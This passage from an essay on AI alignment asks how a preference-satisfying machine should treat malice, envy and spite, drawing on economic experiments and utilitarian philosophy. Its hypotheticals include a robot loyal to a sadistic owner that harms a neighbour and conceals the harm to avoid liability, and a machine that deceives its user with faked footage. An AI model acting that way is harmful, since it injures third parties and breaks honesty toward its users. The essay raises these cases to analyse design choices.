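Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game to remove inequality as a motive as well. They paid 40 students in the Netherlands to evaluate magazine advertisements. The students worked in anonymous pairs, and chance determined how many advertisements each got in a round, so both could expect to earn the same. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's income at no cost. In the open version, the partner could see how much the student had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random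 draw also destroyed up to €1.60, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was to blame.

Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 percent in the hidden one. Students who had earned little were no more destructive than the rest, which counts against envy as the motive. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people take pleasure in being nasty and mostly refrain when they could be caught. They also allowed that students who expected their partners to destroy money may have been retaliating in advance.

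### How much of it is fear

In a one-round version of the game that Jeon and Mago describe, 25.8 percent of people destroyed their partner's money when they could do it secretly, compared with 10 percent when they couldn't. More than half of those who did it secretly expected their partner to do the same to them, as did 86 percent of those who did it openly.

If only one person in each pair can do damage, that person has no reason to attack out of fear. In one experiment, players could pay to wipe out their partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. When both players had this option, 77.8 percent of pairs ended in destruction, and when only one had it, none did. In a similar experiment, about half struck when both could, and 4 percent when only one could. Rates were higher in other one-sided games, up to 15.5 percent. In an online experiment with over 400 Americans, 11.5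 percent reduced a stranger's income at no cost to themselves, without knowing the stranger's income or political party. Envy can hardly have been their motive, because they didn't know whether the stranger had more than they did.

Staněk and colleagues tried to sort people by motive. They gave 300 students in the Czech Republic several chances to burn half of someone's money for free. Each student played the usual game, in which both players decide at once. Each also decided what to do if a partner had burned their money and what to do if the partner hadn't. In another part, the student had half as much money as an inactive partner who couldn't do anything to them. The pattern of answers identified the type:

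| Type | Burns if the partner burned | Burns if the partner didn't | Burns a richer, inactive partner | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | No | No | No | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Yes | No | No | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

The remaining 2 percent gave inconsistent answers. Nearly half the students would burn money only to retaliate against a partner who had burned theirs, and only five out of 300 were spiteful. Staněk and colleagues also ran open and hidden versions of the usual game, and found no significant difference between them. Their sample gave them a 93 percent chance of detecting the difference reported for the earlier one-round game, so this is a serious failure to replicate.

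These categories don't quite match Russell's. "Spiteful" covers both people who want to harm others and people who want to beat them, so it combines malice with pride. The inequality-averse students come closest to being envious, and there were more than three times as many of them as spiteful students. This fits Russell's suspicion that envy is more common than malice, but the support is weak because both groups were so small.

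The study also shows that one nasty act is evidence of spite but not proof. About 26 students burned money in the usual game, including all five spiteful students. If Robbie saw a student burn money, it should therefore raise its probability that the student was spiteful from 1.7 percent to about 19 percent. If it called the student spiteful, it would still be wrong about four times out of five.

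Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed money in about 30 percent of cases, from 14 percent in games about cooperation to 60 percent in games built around feuds. The 30 percent includes everyone who acted from fear, envy or a sense of injustice, so a designer shouldn't take it as the share of malicious people. The one-sided games suggest that the share who destroy without such reasons is much lower. Karakostas and colleagues also found that asking people in advance how they would respond to each possible move tends to increase destruction. Staněk and colleagues used this method and still found only a small number of spiteful students, which makes their result more convincing.

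Even someone who destroys with nothing to fear may not be malicious in Russell's sense. Jeon and Mago propose a utility function with one term for the pleasure of the destructive act and another for a pleasure that grows with the damage. Russell's malicious Alice is happier if Bob's house burns down, no matter who started the fire, whereas a person who just likes starting fires gets no pleasure from having a machine do it for her. Others may destroy because they like having an effect on people. In a field experiment with herders in Namibia, 16 percent of those who destroyed someone's money had also given more than the median amount to a common fund.

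### Machines that estimate how much people care

Engineers have built machines that make this kind of inference, mostly to predict what people will do. In *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Schwarting and colleagues had a self-driving car estimate the "social value orientation" of the drivers around it, a measure from psychology expressed as an angle φ. A driver's utility is cos φ times their own reward plus sin φ times the other driver's. A selfish driver has an angle of zero, and one who weighs both rewards equally has an angle of 45 degrees. A driver with a negative angle would accept a loss to make someone else worse off. These estimates reduced the error in predicting drivers' paths by 25 percent.

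The tangent of the angle is the ratio r from the start of this section. The kind but envious Alice and the mildly caring Alice would both have an angle of about 9 degrees. The shared angle doesn't matter for a self-driving car, because both Alices would let it merge in the same circumstances. It matters for Robbie if the designer wants envy to count for less than kindness, because Robbie couldn't work out how much of Alice's utility to leave out even if it predicted her perfectly.

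More recent work has taken on harder versions of the problem. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* estimates both what AI agents want for themselves and how much they care about the others, but it uses a single altruism level, with no separate term for envy. Stanley and colleagues did separate caring from feelings about being ahead or behind, but they set the payoffs themselves, so they knew how much money every choice was worth. A household robot would have to infer from the same behaviour how much Bob values his new kitchen, how much Alice likes or dislikes his having it, and why.

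### Hiding malice

So far, Alice has not tried to hide anything. Once people know that the machine discounts malice, some of them will.

A malicious person can most easily pass off her malice as self-interest. Suppose Alice has a caring coefficient of −0.5, Bob is indifferent to her, and Robbie gives malice no weight. Robbie then divides the 12 units of food equally. But if Alice convinces Robbie that food does her twice as much good as it does Bob, the effective weights become 2 and 1, and she gets 8 units to his 4, the same split as if Robbie had counted her malice in full. The lie is hard to detect because when two people divide a fixed amount of food, a greedy person and a malicious one both want all of it. To keep it up, Alice only has to avoid harming Bob when she would gain nothing for herself.

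She could also appeal to justice. Nam, Jens and Krupnikov, who studied reactions to taxes on the wealthy, suggest that people who say they want to curb inequality may be motivated at least as much by a wish to punish the rich, perhaps partly because they expect to enjoy it. Such people may be sincere, since they may not know their own motives. Robbie could offer them a policy that helps the poor just as much but costs the rich less, and see whether they are disappointed. But disappointment would not prove malice, because a person may also object to the rich keeping money she thinks they got unfairly.

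Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed less often when other participants could observe them, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in rural Namibia in which destruction fell from 29.8 to 15.8 percent when participants had to tell the experimenter their decisions in person. A household robot is always watching, so it may see less malice than there is.

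Fickinger and colleagues proved limits on what a robot can do about deliberate deception. In their model, several people show a robot what they want, earning some reward as they do so, and the robot then acts for all of them. When the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, the limit from voting theory described earlier applies, and only a dictatorship or a choice between two outcomes rules out strategic behaviour. Choosing a rule by lottery doesn't help much, because each rule in the lottery must still either depend on one person alone or allow only two outcomes.

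They also showed how a person could mislead a robot that uses a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Two simulated people each demonstrated a path across a small grid, and the robot inferred a single set of preferences from both paths. When their preferences were similar, the second person did best by taking the path she actually preferred. When the first person cared only about something that didn't interest the second, the second did better by taking a path she liked less, because it pulled the robot's estimate toward her own preferences. Malice creates this kind of conflict by definition, since Alice wants Bob to have less of whatever he wants.

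More encouragingly, people can lose more by lying about their preferences than they gain. Suppose each person makes a series of choices and enjoys the results, and then the robot makes one choice for everybody. If Alice fakes her preferences, she loses something on each fake choice, and the most she can gain at the end is the value of her favourite option. Say that option is worth 0.6 to her and the next best 0.4, so she loses at least 0.2 on each fake choice. If she fakes more than a tenth of her choices, she loses over 0.02 per choice on average. After more than 30 choices, she has lost more than 0.6 and would have done better to be honest.

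This protects Bob less than it seems to, because the robot in that example acts only once. A household robot might act for years on what it has learned, which makes a successful lie much more valuable. The guarantee in the follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, described earlier, would fail if the robot did too much of the work. The 2026 algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that one person has the assistant to herself and so has no reason to lie, which means they don't address the problem.

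The robot in Fickinger and colleagues' model also counts everyone's rewards in full. A robot that discounts malice gives Alice another reason to lie, because it will give her malicious preferences less weight if she reveals them. It also gives Bob a reason to mislead Robbie by provoking Alice into a few acts of revenge, since Robbie may then start to interpret her ordinary wish for a bigger share as malice and give Bob more of the food.

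## Counting hostile preferences in full

A designer could have the machine count hostile preferences like any others. The machine would then not need to identify malice, and people would have no reason to hide it. Russell's first principle, as written, implies this approach, because it requires the machine to satisfy human preferences and includes no exceptions.

Under full counting, people could still gain by lying. An Alice with a caring coefficient of −0.5 gets 8 of the 12 units of food in the earlier examples, and if she convinces Robbie that it is −0.9, she gets almost 11. But as long as Robbie gives everyone's own well-being a weight of 1, he no longer has to work out whether she is malicious or envious.

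### A loyal robot with a sadistic owner

Full counting is most dangerous when the machine serves only one person. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that an AI system aligned only with its operator takes account of other people only as far as the operator is altruistic. In Russell's notation, a robot loyal to Harriet maximises her utility alone, so it weights Bob's well-being by her caring coefficient towards him.

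If Harriet is indifferent to others, the weight she places on their well-being is zero. In *Human Compatible*, her robot walks past someone having a heart attack because her ice cream would melt if it stopped. If she is a sadist, the weight is negative, and the robot has a reason to hurt Bob whenever her enjoyment would outweigh any downside to her. Russell expects the robot to look for ways to do this and find them. It would also have to tell her afterwards, since she has to know about the harm to enjoy it.

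Much of the harm could be legal. The robot might outbid Bob for every house he wants, or report each small breach of the building code to the city. Lawmakers could ban these tactics, but the robot would move on to others, and Russell imagines societies passing hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. He thinks people mostly don't exploit such loopholes because they understand the moral principle behind a law or aren't ingenious enough. A loyal robot would be ingenious enough, and it would respect the principle only if Harriet cared about it.

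Some people have proposed strict liability instead. Harriet would pay for any damage her robot did, as dog owners in most American states pay when their dog bites a child. The robot would then have a reason to keep her from having to pay, but it could do that by avoiding detection. Suppose she would enjoy ruining Bob's holiday as much as receiving $100, and the penalty is $10,000. Ruining the holiday is still worthwhile for her if the chance of discovery is below 1 percent. A $100,000 penalty lowers that threshold to 0.1 percent, so a higher penalty mainly rewards better concealment.

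Russell may be a little too pessimistic here. The robot's report to Harriet makes her a witness and may leave a record. Bob may also have a capable robot of his own looking for evidence, though his safety would then depend on which robot was better at its job.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes another proposed limit, based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people could use AI for anything except harming others. If this is one more rule imposed on a robot that still pursues Harriet's preferences, the robot will look for harms that the rule's wording doesn't cover. Russell concludes that the robot itself has to give weight to other people's preferences.

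### When the machine serves everyone

When the machine adds Bob's utility to Harriet's, the weight on his well-being rises from C to 1 + C. The extra 1 protects him well against a single enemy. Suppose Harriet's coefficient C is −0.5, and the machine could do something that lowers Bob's well-being by 10 units without raising anyone else's. A machine serving only Harriet would count a gain of 5 and do it. A machine serving both of them would count a net loss of 5 and not do it, unless C were below −1, meaning that Harriet enjoyed Bob's losses more than he minded them.

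This protection can fail when Bob has many enemies. With *n* other people, his effective weight is

1 + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

where each C is one of those people's coefficients towards him. Now suppose that each of them has a coefficient of −0.002. This is a very mild dislike. Such a person would accept a minute of discomfort only if it cost Bob more than eight hours of it.

| People who mildly dislike Bob | Bob's effective weight | His weight if he also has three close friends (C = 0.5 each) |
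|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | −3 | −1.5 |

If there are 500 such people and Bob has no friends, the machine gives his suffering no weight. With 1,000, it counts harm to him as a benefit, and would take almost a unit of well-being from somebody else to make him lose one. None of the thousand is a sadist in any ordinary sense. Three close friends would be enough to protect Bob, so the people most at risk are those who have nobody who cares about them.

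### Whether the coefficients would add up

One objection to this sum is that it counts Bob's well-being too many times. *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* (Ng, 1999) gives an example with two people, the second of whom cares half as much about the first as about herself. Option x gives them welfare levels of 2 and 7, and option y gives them 6 and 2. Option x has the higher total welfare, 9 to 8, but option y has the higher total utility, 11 to 10. The sum of utilities counts the first person's welfare one and a half times because the second person cares about him.

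Ng counts feelings about other people when they affect the happiness of the person who has them. If a mother grieves for her child, for example, her grief is part of her own welfare. He leaves out concern that has no such effect, and he treats malice the same way. If the thousand people merely prefer that Bob do badly, Ng would drop their coefficients and Bob's weight would return to 1. If they would enjoy his suffering, Ng would count their pleasure and the sum would stay the same.

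Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, similarly observe that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare. But a designer who adopted Ng's solution would no longer count preferences in full. Ng acknowledges this, since he argues that planners should maximise happiness instead of preferences.

The formula also assumes that people's enjoyment grows in proportion to Bob's losses, but it might grow more slowly as the losses mount. Suppose that when Bob loses *s* units, each of the thousand gains 0.002 × ln(1 + *s*). The first small loss pleases them as much as it did under the original formula, and later ones please them less. The machine would still harm Bob, but it would stop after taking one unit, whereas under the original formula it would never have a reason to stop.

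The same sum applies to groups. In a country where a minority of 100,000 people faces a majority 99 times as large, the minority's weights would fall to zero if each member of the majority had a coefficient of only about −0.0000001 towards each member of the minority, and nobody had any other feelings about anyone else. Someone with that coefficient would go hungry for a day only if it made every member of the minority go hungry for more than three months. Much ordinary prejudice is probably stronger than that, so counting hostile preferences in full puts large minorities at risk as well as single notorious people.

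Kindness adds up too. The experiment by Stanley and colleagues suggested that people typically have a coefficient of roughly 0.1 towards a stranger. If a thousand people felt that way about Bob, his weight would be 101, and about one in six of them would have to switch to −0.5 to reduce it to zero. This is reassuring if most people are kind, but Bob's own stake in his life would make up only 1 part in 101 of his weight, so the machine's treatment of him would depend almost entirely on how popular he is.

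Bob's weight would also depend on measurement errors. Suppose Robbie estimates each coefficient with a typical error of 0.05, which would be very accurate given how hard it is to separate people's motives. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the sum of a thousand coefficients is about 1.6. If Robbie also underestimates every coefficient by just 0.002, that lowers the sum by 2. Either error could make Bob's weight negative even if the thousand people are indifferent to him.

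### Smart and Hare in defence of full counting

Some utilitarians accept that evil pleasures and desires count, but argue that this does no harm in practice. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart imagines a universe whose only conscious being is delighted by his false belief that others exist and are in torment. Smart considers this universe better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant has the same belief but grieves over it, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to hurt.

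Smart admits that the sadist repels him. He compares this feeling to the distaste for cheese that someone might have if he got an electric shock every time he tasted it as a child. Sadists in our world always do harm, so we have learned to dislike sadism itself. If a sadist's schemes always backfired and helped people, we would think better of him. On this view, a pleasure is bad only if it leads to harm. Smart doesn't mind much if others disagree, because he thinks that in all real cases the harm is reason enough to abhor sadism.

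R. M. Hare reaches a similar position from a different starting point, in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. He thinks that to judge an action morally, we have to imagine ourselves in the position of everyone it affects, with their desires instead of ours, and weigh each desire by its strength, including a sadist's. If a Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, Hare's theory would require us to satisfy it. He replies that no actual Nazi had a desire anywhere near that strong.

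Hare gives three reasons why an ordinary sadist would almost never get his way. The victim's suffering normally outweighs the sadist's pleasure, the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or a cure, and letting him do as he likes would have enormous side effects. Hare also counts only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, which should weaken any hatred that rests on false beliefs.

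Critics invent cases where none of this helps, and Hare thinks such cases prove little. He argues that people need general principles they can teach their children and apply under stress, and that our moral intuitions come from those principles. Only someone like an archangel, with all the facts and no bias, could safely calculate each case individually. We should choose our principles for the situations people are likely to face, so a fantastic case in which the sadist's preferences outweigh the victims' shouldn't affect our choice.

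### What changes with a machine

Smart and Hare wrote about harm that people do to each other. A machine could act in secret, operate on a much larger scale, and calculate each case separately.

A large audience undermines the claim that the victim suffers more than the sadist enjoys, because that claim compares only two people. *Thrown to the Lions* (2011), a discussion question from Michael Sandel's Harvard course on justice, is about whether a utilitarian could object to lions killing Christians in the Colosseum if enough Romans enjoyed watching. Suppose the victim loses forty good years. With 50,000 spectators, their total enjoyment equals that loss if each one's enjoyment is worth about seven hours of good life. If a machine broadcast the killing to a hundred million people, about 13 seconds each would be enough. Hare looked for a fanatic with an extraordinarily strong desire and rightly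 found none, but weak desires are enough if the audience is large.

The side effects Hare had in mind presumably include fear, imitation and a loss of trust. Most of these depend on people finding out what happened. A machine that can make harm look like bad luck avoids them, leaving only the victim's own loss.

Hare can reply to this because he believes that frustrating someone's desire harms them even if they never learn of it. He says, for example, that people who cheat him in secret harm his interests. So if most people want to live in a society where machines don't secretly torment anyone, each secret act of torment harms all of them. Smart can't give this reply, at least if he counts only happiness, because frustrating a desire doesn't make people less happy if they never find out. But Hare's reply works only if enough people object strongly enough, and a hated person can't rely on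 that.

Substitute pleasures are a better defence, and a capable machine should be better than people at finding them. It could even turn Harriet into Smart's deluded sadist by showing her a convincing film of Bob in agony while he is safe at home. If only her pleasure counts, the film gives her everything she wanted without harming Bob, so the machine should always prefer it to making him suffer.

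Russell's machine satisfies preferences, however, and Harriet may want Bob to actually suffer. Hare's view of secret cheating counts against him here, since it implies that fooling Harriet harms her too. A fake would still usually be better, because it spares Bob. But a designer would have to accept a machine that lies to its users, and once Harriet knew that it lied, she would probably want proof that Bob was suffering.

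That leaves Hare's advice to ignore fantastic cases, which he assumes are too rare to matter. This is reasonable for one person making a few moral decisions a week. But if machines make a billion decisions a day, a one-in-a-million case comes up a thousand times daily. A machine that maximises a total also searches for the actions with the highest total, so if harming an unpopular person would raise the total anywhere, it will tend to find the opportunity.

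A defender could answer that the machine should follow general principles too. Russell accepts that a machine with limited computing power may do better by relying on moral rules than by calculating everything, much as a chess program uses a catalogue of standard openings. The measurement errors described above are a good reason for a rule against harming people for other people's enjoyment, since a machine that can't tell whether Bob's weight is 1 or −1 shouldn't hurt him based on its estimate. But a machine that always follows this rule no longer counts hostile preferences in full, at least in practice. And if the machine's mistakes are the only reason for the rule, that reason weakens as the machine makes fewer of them.

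Smart is still right about harmless pleasures. If Harriet enjoys violent novels, or likes imagining her rival's humiliation, a machine has no reason to deprive her of that. But his claim that the harm done by sadism is always reason enough to oppose it fails if the machine counts everyone's pleasure, because the enjoyment might outweigh the harm.

### Who decides which preferences are evil

Full counting also means that nobody has to draw up a list of evil preferences, which is an advantage however often sadists would win. Russell doesn't want AI researchers deciding what people should want, and a government or company with that power could abuse it. For example, a corrupt minister might want voters' wish to remove him from his job classified as malice, because losing it would make him worse off.

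Honest people would also disagree about what belongs on the list. In their introduction, Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. He may want to spoil her evening, or he may sincerely believe the book would hurt her. Sen and Williams think his wish about her reading, however strong, can matter less than his wish about his own, because what she reads is up to her. Someone else might call him malicious or merely nosy.

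But a designer who counts everything has also made a moral choice. Adding up everyone's scores is only one way to combine preferences, and when other methods would lead to different decisions, whoever picks the method in effect picks the decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on the alternatives, recommends stating each method's moral assumptions openly so that people can compare them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), which studies AI systems that make recommendations to groups, adds that a system's ability to apply several methods doesn't settle who has the authority to choose between them.

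Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, doubts that the preferences people reveal through their behaviour should have authority over what machines do, partly because some of those preferences are malicious. He also warns that a machine guided by preferences may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system will almost certainly do harm if most of the people who rate its answers during training don't notice certain kinds of discrimination.

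The fear of letting someone decide which preferences are evil is therefore a good reason to keep any list of exceptions short and public, with clear rules about who may change it. It is a weaker reason to have no list, because then the thousand people who dislike Bob would decide how the machine treats him.

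## Leaving hostile preferences out

The simplest exception is for any preference that somebody else be worse off. John Harsanyi, whose preference utilitarianism Russell follows, proposed roughly this in 1977, in an essay that Sen and Williams later reprinted. He first replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, meaning those they would have if they knew all the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. This removes a man's wish to see his neighbour ruined if he has it only because he wrongly believes the neighbour robbed him. But some people would still want to hurt others after any amount of reflection, and Harsanyi thought those preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, should get no weight.

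### The argument from goodwill

Harsanyi thinks that, for a utilitarian, our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Because I wish X well, I have a reason to help him get what he wants. But my goodwill toward him, however strong, can't oblige me to help him hurt Y out of sheer malice. X remains a member of the moral community, and his wishes for food and safety count as much as anyone's, but his hostile preferences don't count.

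Smart could object that goodwill towards a sadist surely includes wanting him to be happy. Goodwill towards X often leads us to make Y worse off. If X is starving, someone who wishes them both well will take some of Y's food for him. But X would be just as content with food from somewhere else, so his well-wisher can regret Y's loss and try to keep it small. Anyone who satisfies a sadist's wish to see Y suffer has to aim at Y's loss itself. A parent might console a jealous child with a treat, but wouldn't take away her brother's birthday present so that she could enjoy seeing him cry.

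This is a good argument for someone who thinks moral duties come from goodwill, but someone who starts from total happiness, as Smart does, has no particular reason to accept it.

An example from Amartya Sen may persuade people who are undecided. Chang (2000) uses it in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* to argue against the view that only amounts of utility matter. In one society, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Each person has the same utility in both societies. A machine that only adds up utilities must rate the two societies equally, but one that leaves out sadistic pleasure can prefer the tax.

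*Human Compatible* quotes Harsanyi's principle just before Russell's remark about a cautious thumb on the scales, but the quotation ends before the words about sadism, ill will and malice. A designer would need those words. Without them, the principle would mean that Robbie never has a duty to help X in a way that hurts Y, even when both are only competing for the same job. Russell also writes that Harsanyi would ignore the preferences of people who want to reduce the well-being of others. Taken literally, that would mean ignoring all of a sadist's preferences, even the one for dinner, whereas Harsanyi would ignore only the sadistic ones.

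### What "ignore" could mean

A programmer told to ignore hostile preferences could write at least three different procedures. The kind but envious Alice from earlier has a caring coefficient of 0.5, and her envy and pride coefficients add up to 0.3. Once Robbie has rescaled her utility so that her own well-being has a weight of 1, Bob's well-being has a weight of 0.154.

- Flooring: Robbie changes a negative coefficient to zero and leaves a positive one alone. Alice's coefficient stays at 0.154, so the result is the same as under full counting.
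- Subtraction: Robbie removes the malice, envy and pride and keeps the kindness. Her coefficient becomes 0.5.
- Counting well-being only: Robbie disregards all concern for others, whether kind or hostile. Her coefficient becomes 0.

The next table shows how many of the 12 units of food Bob would get from each of four Alices if he had no feelings about her.

| Alice | Full counting | Flooring | Subtraction | Well-being only |
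|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (C = 0.5), no envy or pride | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Kind, mildly envious (E + P = 0.3) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Kind, very envious (E + P = 2) | 4 | 6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Malicious (C = −0.5) | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Subtraction is closest to what Harsanyi wrote, since he wanted to exclude one part of a person and keep the rest. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the very envious Alice and the malicious Alice make all the same choices, so Robbie can't tell from those choices whether to give Bob 7.2 units or 6. Flooring treats these two Alices alike and needs only the ratio that Robbie can learn from behaviour. But under flooring, mild envy still offsets kindness, so Bob gets 0.8 units less than he would if the mildly envious Alice felt no envy.

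Flooring has two technical problems. One is that Robbie has to rescale Alice's utility before he deletes the negative term. In Russell's formula, the very envious Alice has the utility 3wA − 1.5wB. If Robbie deletes the second term without rescaling, 3wA is left, and Alice gets 9 units of food because she is envious.

The other problem is that setting noisy negative estimates to zero biases the weights upward. In the earlier example of a thousand people who are indifferent to Bob, with a typical error of 0.05, about half of the estimates come out negative, and Robbie sets them to zero. The positive errors remain and add a total of about 20 to Bob's weight. Bob would then have a weight of 21, while a hermit whom nobody knows would have a weight of 1. Robbie could remove most of this bias by setting only the clearly negative coefficients to zero. But then a dislike as mild as −0.002, which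 is far too small to detect in one person, would count again.

### Leaving out kindness as well

Flooring and subtraction protect Bob from people who are hostile to him, but he can still get less than people who have more friends. Suppose a hundred people share a supply of food, with ninety in one group and ten in another. Everyone has a coefficient of 0.1 towards each other member of their own group and 0 towards members of the other group. Nobody is hostile, so there is nothing to exclude. But a member of the majority has an effective weight of 1 + 89 × 0.1 = 9.9, and a member of the minority has 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Robbie would give each member of the majority more than five times as much food as each member of the minority.

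The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of result. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he separated personal preferences, which are about what I get, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. His example is a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may like the policy because he wants a better chance of admission, which is a personal preference. He may also like it out of contempt for black people, which is an external preference. Dworkin classed special sympathy for other white people as external too, even if the applicant wishes nobody harm. He thought a utilitarian should count only personal preferences, because otherwise a person's share depends partly on how much others respect or like him.

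Dworkin described counting external preferences as "double counting". H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving them out is undercounting, since it ignores something the applicant wants. Chang thinks Hart has a point, because we see double counting only if we have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he had used the phrase to summarize his argument, not as an argument in itself.

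He also argued that a utilitarian can't be neutral about Nazism. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they must believe that a Nazi's political preferences are wrong, and it would be inconsistent to help fulfil them. Chang answers that a utilitarian can, without contradiction, think a theory false and still count the wishes of those who believe it. But this puts the utilitarian in the strange position of making some people worse off to satisfy beliefs he regards as baseless. Chang instead excludes external preferences because, if the point of adding up preferences is to show everyone equal concern, the sum shouldn't include preferences that deny some people equal concern.

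By 1988 Harsanyi had adopted Dworkin's view. In a passage Chang quotes from *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), Harsanyi concedes that counting every preference in full would favour killing all the Jews if there were enough Nazis for each Jew. He then endorses leaving out all external preferences, including altruistic ones. His earlier argument doesn't justify leaving out altruistic preferences, because wishing X well does give me a reason to help the daughter he loves. To leave out X's love for her, Harsanyi needs the separate argument about equal concern.

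Ng thinks that Harsanyi and Dworkin excluded too much. Ng counts feelings about other people when they affect a person's own happiness. Suppose a lottery will decide which of two similar people dies. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who would grieve for her. Most people would hope that the second survives, and Ng agrees.

To show that people can also care about others when doing so has no effect on their own happiness, he imagines a devil who makes you press one of two buttons. One sends you to perfect bliss and everyone else to hell. The other makes you very slightly less happy and gives everyone else a pleasant life. Most people would press the second button, even though they would forget the choice at once and so couldn't feel guilty about pressing the first.

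Ng's distinction does little against malice, however, because he would also have to count the delight of anyone who wanted the friendless person dead.

Counting only well-being would keep the delight out, but it can also give Robbie a reason to stop people from being kind. For example, Bob loves his newborn daughter Alice twice as much as himself. Robbie gives them 6 units each, and Bob wants to pass 2 of his to Alice. Robbie calculates that this would lower total well-being by about 0.12, because Bob would lose more than Alice would gain, so Robbie has a reason to stop him. Chang makes the same complaint about Dworkin's theory, which would give a planner a reason to stop environmentalists from recycling if they do it only out of conviction.

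He would let people's concern for others govern what they do with their own share, and exclude it only when acting on it would take something from someone who objects. Robbie would divide the food equally and then not interfere with what Bob does with his share. This seems the best version of the proposal, because it keeps popularity from affecting the division without treating generosity as a mistake.

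### Telling people what to want

Harsanyi's proposal to exclude hostile preferences is in tension with his own principle of preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. Russell quotes this principle to support his rule that AI researchers shouldn't decide what people ought to want.

Excluding malicious preferences can be combined with preference autonomy because that principle concerns what is good for a given person. Harsanyi can agree that a sadist would enjoy his victim's pain, and even that the sadist's life would go better for it, and still deny that anyone else has to help him. A taxi driver who refuses to take a man to frighten his ex-wife isn't telling him what to want. Similarly, Robbie would still learn Alice's preferences as accurately as possible, including the malicious ones, because it needs to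 know about them to predict what she will do.

Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues against Harsanyi's rule that only "true" preferences count. Harsanyi asks us to judge each person's situation by that person's own attitudes. Heath objects that if some of those attitudes are true and others false, an observer must first decide which ones to adopt when imagining being that person, and can do so only by the observer's own standards. Heath worries that the government would then force people to buy sensible insurance or visit the dentist twice a year.

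These worries are about overruling people for their own good, whereas Robbie would ignore Alice's malice for Bob's good. Heath's own standard seems to allow this. He quotes with approval the view that a person may turn down the most reasonable bargain as long as this doesn't interfere with anyone else's freedom, and a malicious person wants to interfere with it.

But Heath's charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. Harsanyi argues for giving everyone equal weight by considering what a rational observer would choose with an equal chance of being anybody, complete with that person's tastes. Suppose the observer is equally likely to be a malicious Alice, with a coefficient of −0.5, or an indifferent Bob. The observer maximises the average of their utilities and so chooses 8 units for Alice and 4 for Bob, which is the full-counting result.

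Chang discusses a similar complaint by the legal scholar Eric Rakowski, that utilitarians who exclude external preferences abandon the idea behind their theory. Chang answers that this is true if the idea is the gamble of a self-interested observer, but that exclusion serves the idea if it is equal concern for everyone.

Harsanyi used both ideas, but they conflict over hostile preferences. A designer who excludes these preferences is therefore adding a moral premise, and can't present the exclusion as following from the goal of satisfying preferences. The exclusion also adds an exception to Russell's first principle.

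### When everyone wants less

If Robbie ignores malice, it can end up refusing something that everybody wants. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a coefficient of −1.5 on the other's well-being, and Robbie can give them a well-being of either 2 each or 3 each. At 3 each, Alice's utility is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. At 2 each, it is 2 − 3 = −1. Bob's utilities are the same, so both prefer 2 each. But Robbie compares only their total well-being, which is 4 or 6, and gives them 3 each.

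Economists call the rule that Robbie breaks here the weak Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. With two people and flooring, Robbie breaks it only if both are malicious and their coefficients multiply to more than 1. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem helps to explain why, since it leaves open how much weight each person's utility gets. Suppose Alice's coefficient is −0.5 and Bob's is 0. Then

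wA + wB = UA + 1.5UB

Ignoring Alice's malice is therefore the same as counting both utilities in full and giving Bob's one and a half times as much weight as hers. Hart could fairly call this undercounting Alice, but it never overrules the two of them when they agree. When both coefficients are −1.5, the equation becomes

wA + wB = −2UA − 2UB

Both weights are now negative, which means that Robbie works against what Alice and Bob want overall.

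In a large group, much weaker hostility is enough to make everyone prefer a lower level of well-being for all. Suppose each of 1,001 people has a coefficient of −0.002 towards each of the others. If everyone's well-being falls from 3 to 2, each person loses 1 unit and gains 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 from the losses of the rest. All 1,001 would choose the lower level, and Robbie would overrule them. Any coefficient below −0.001 would have the same effect.

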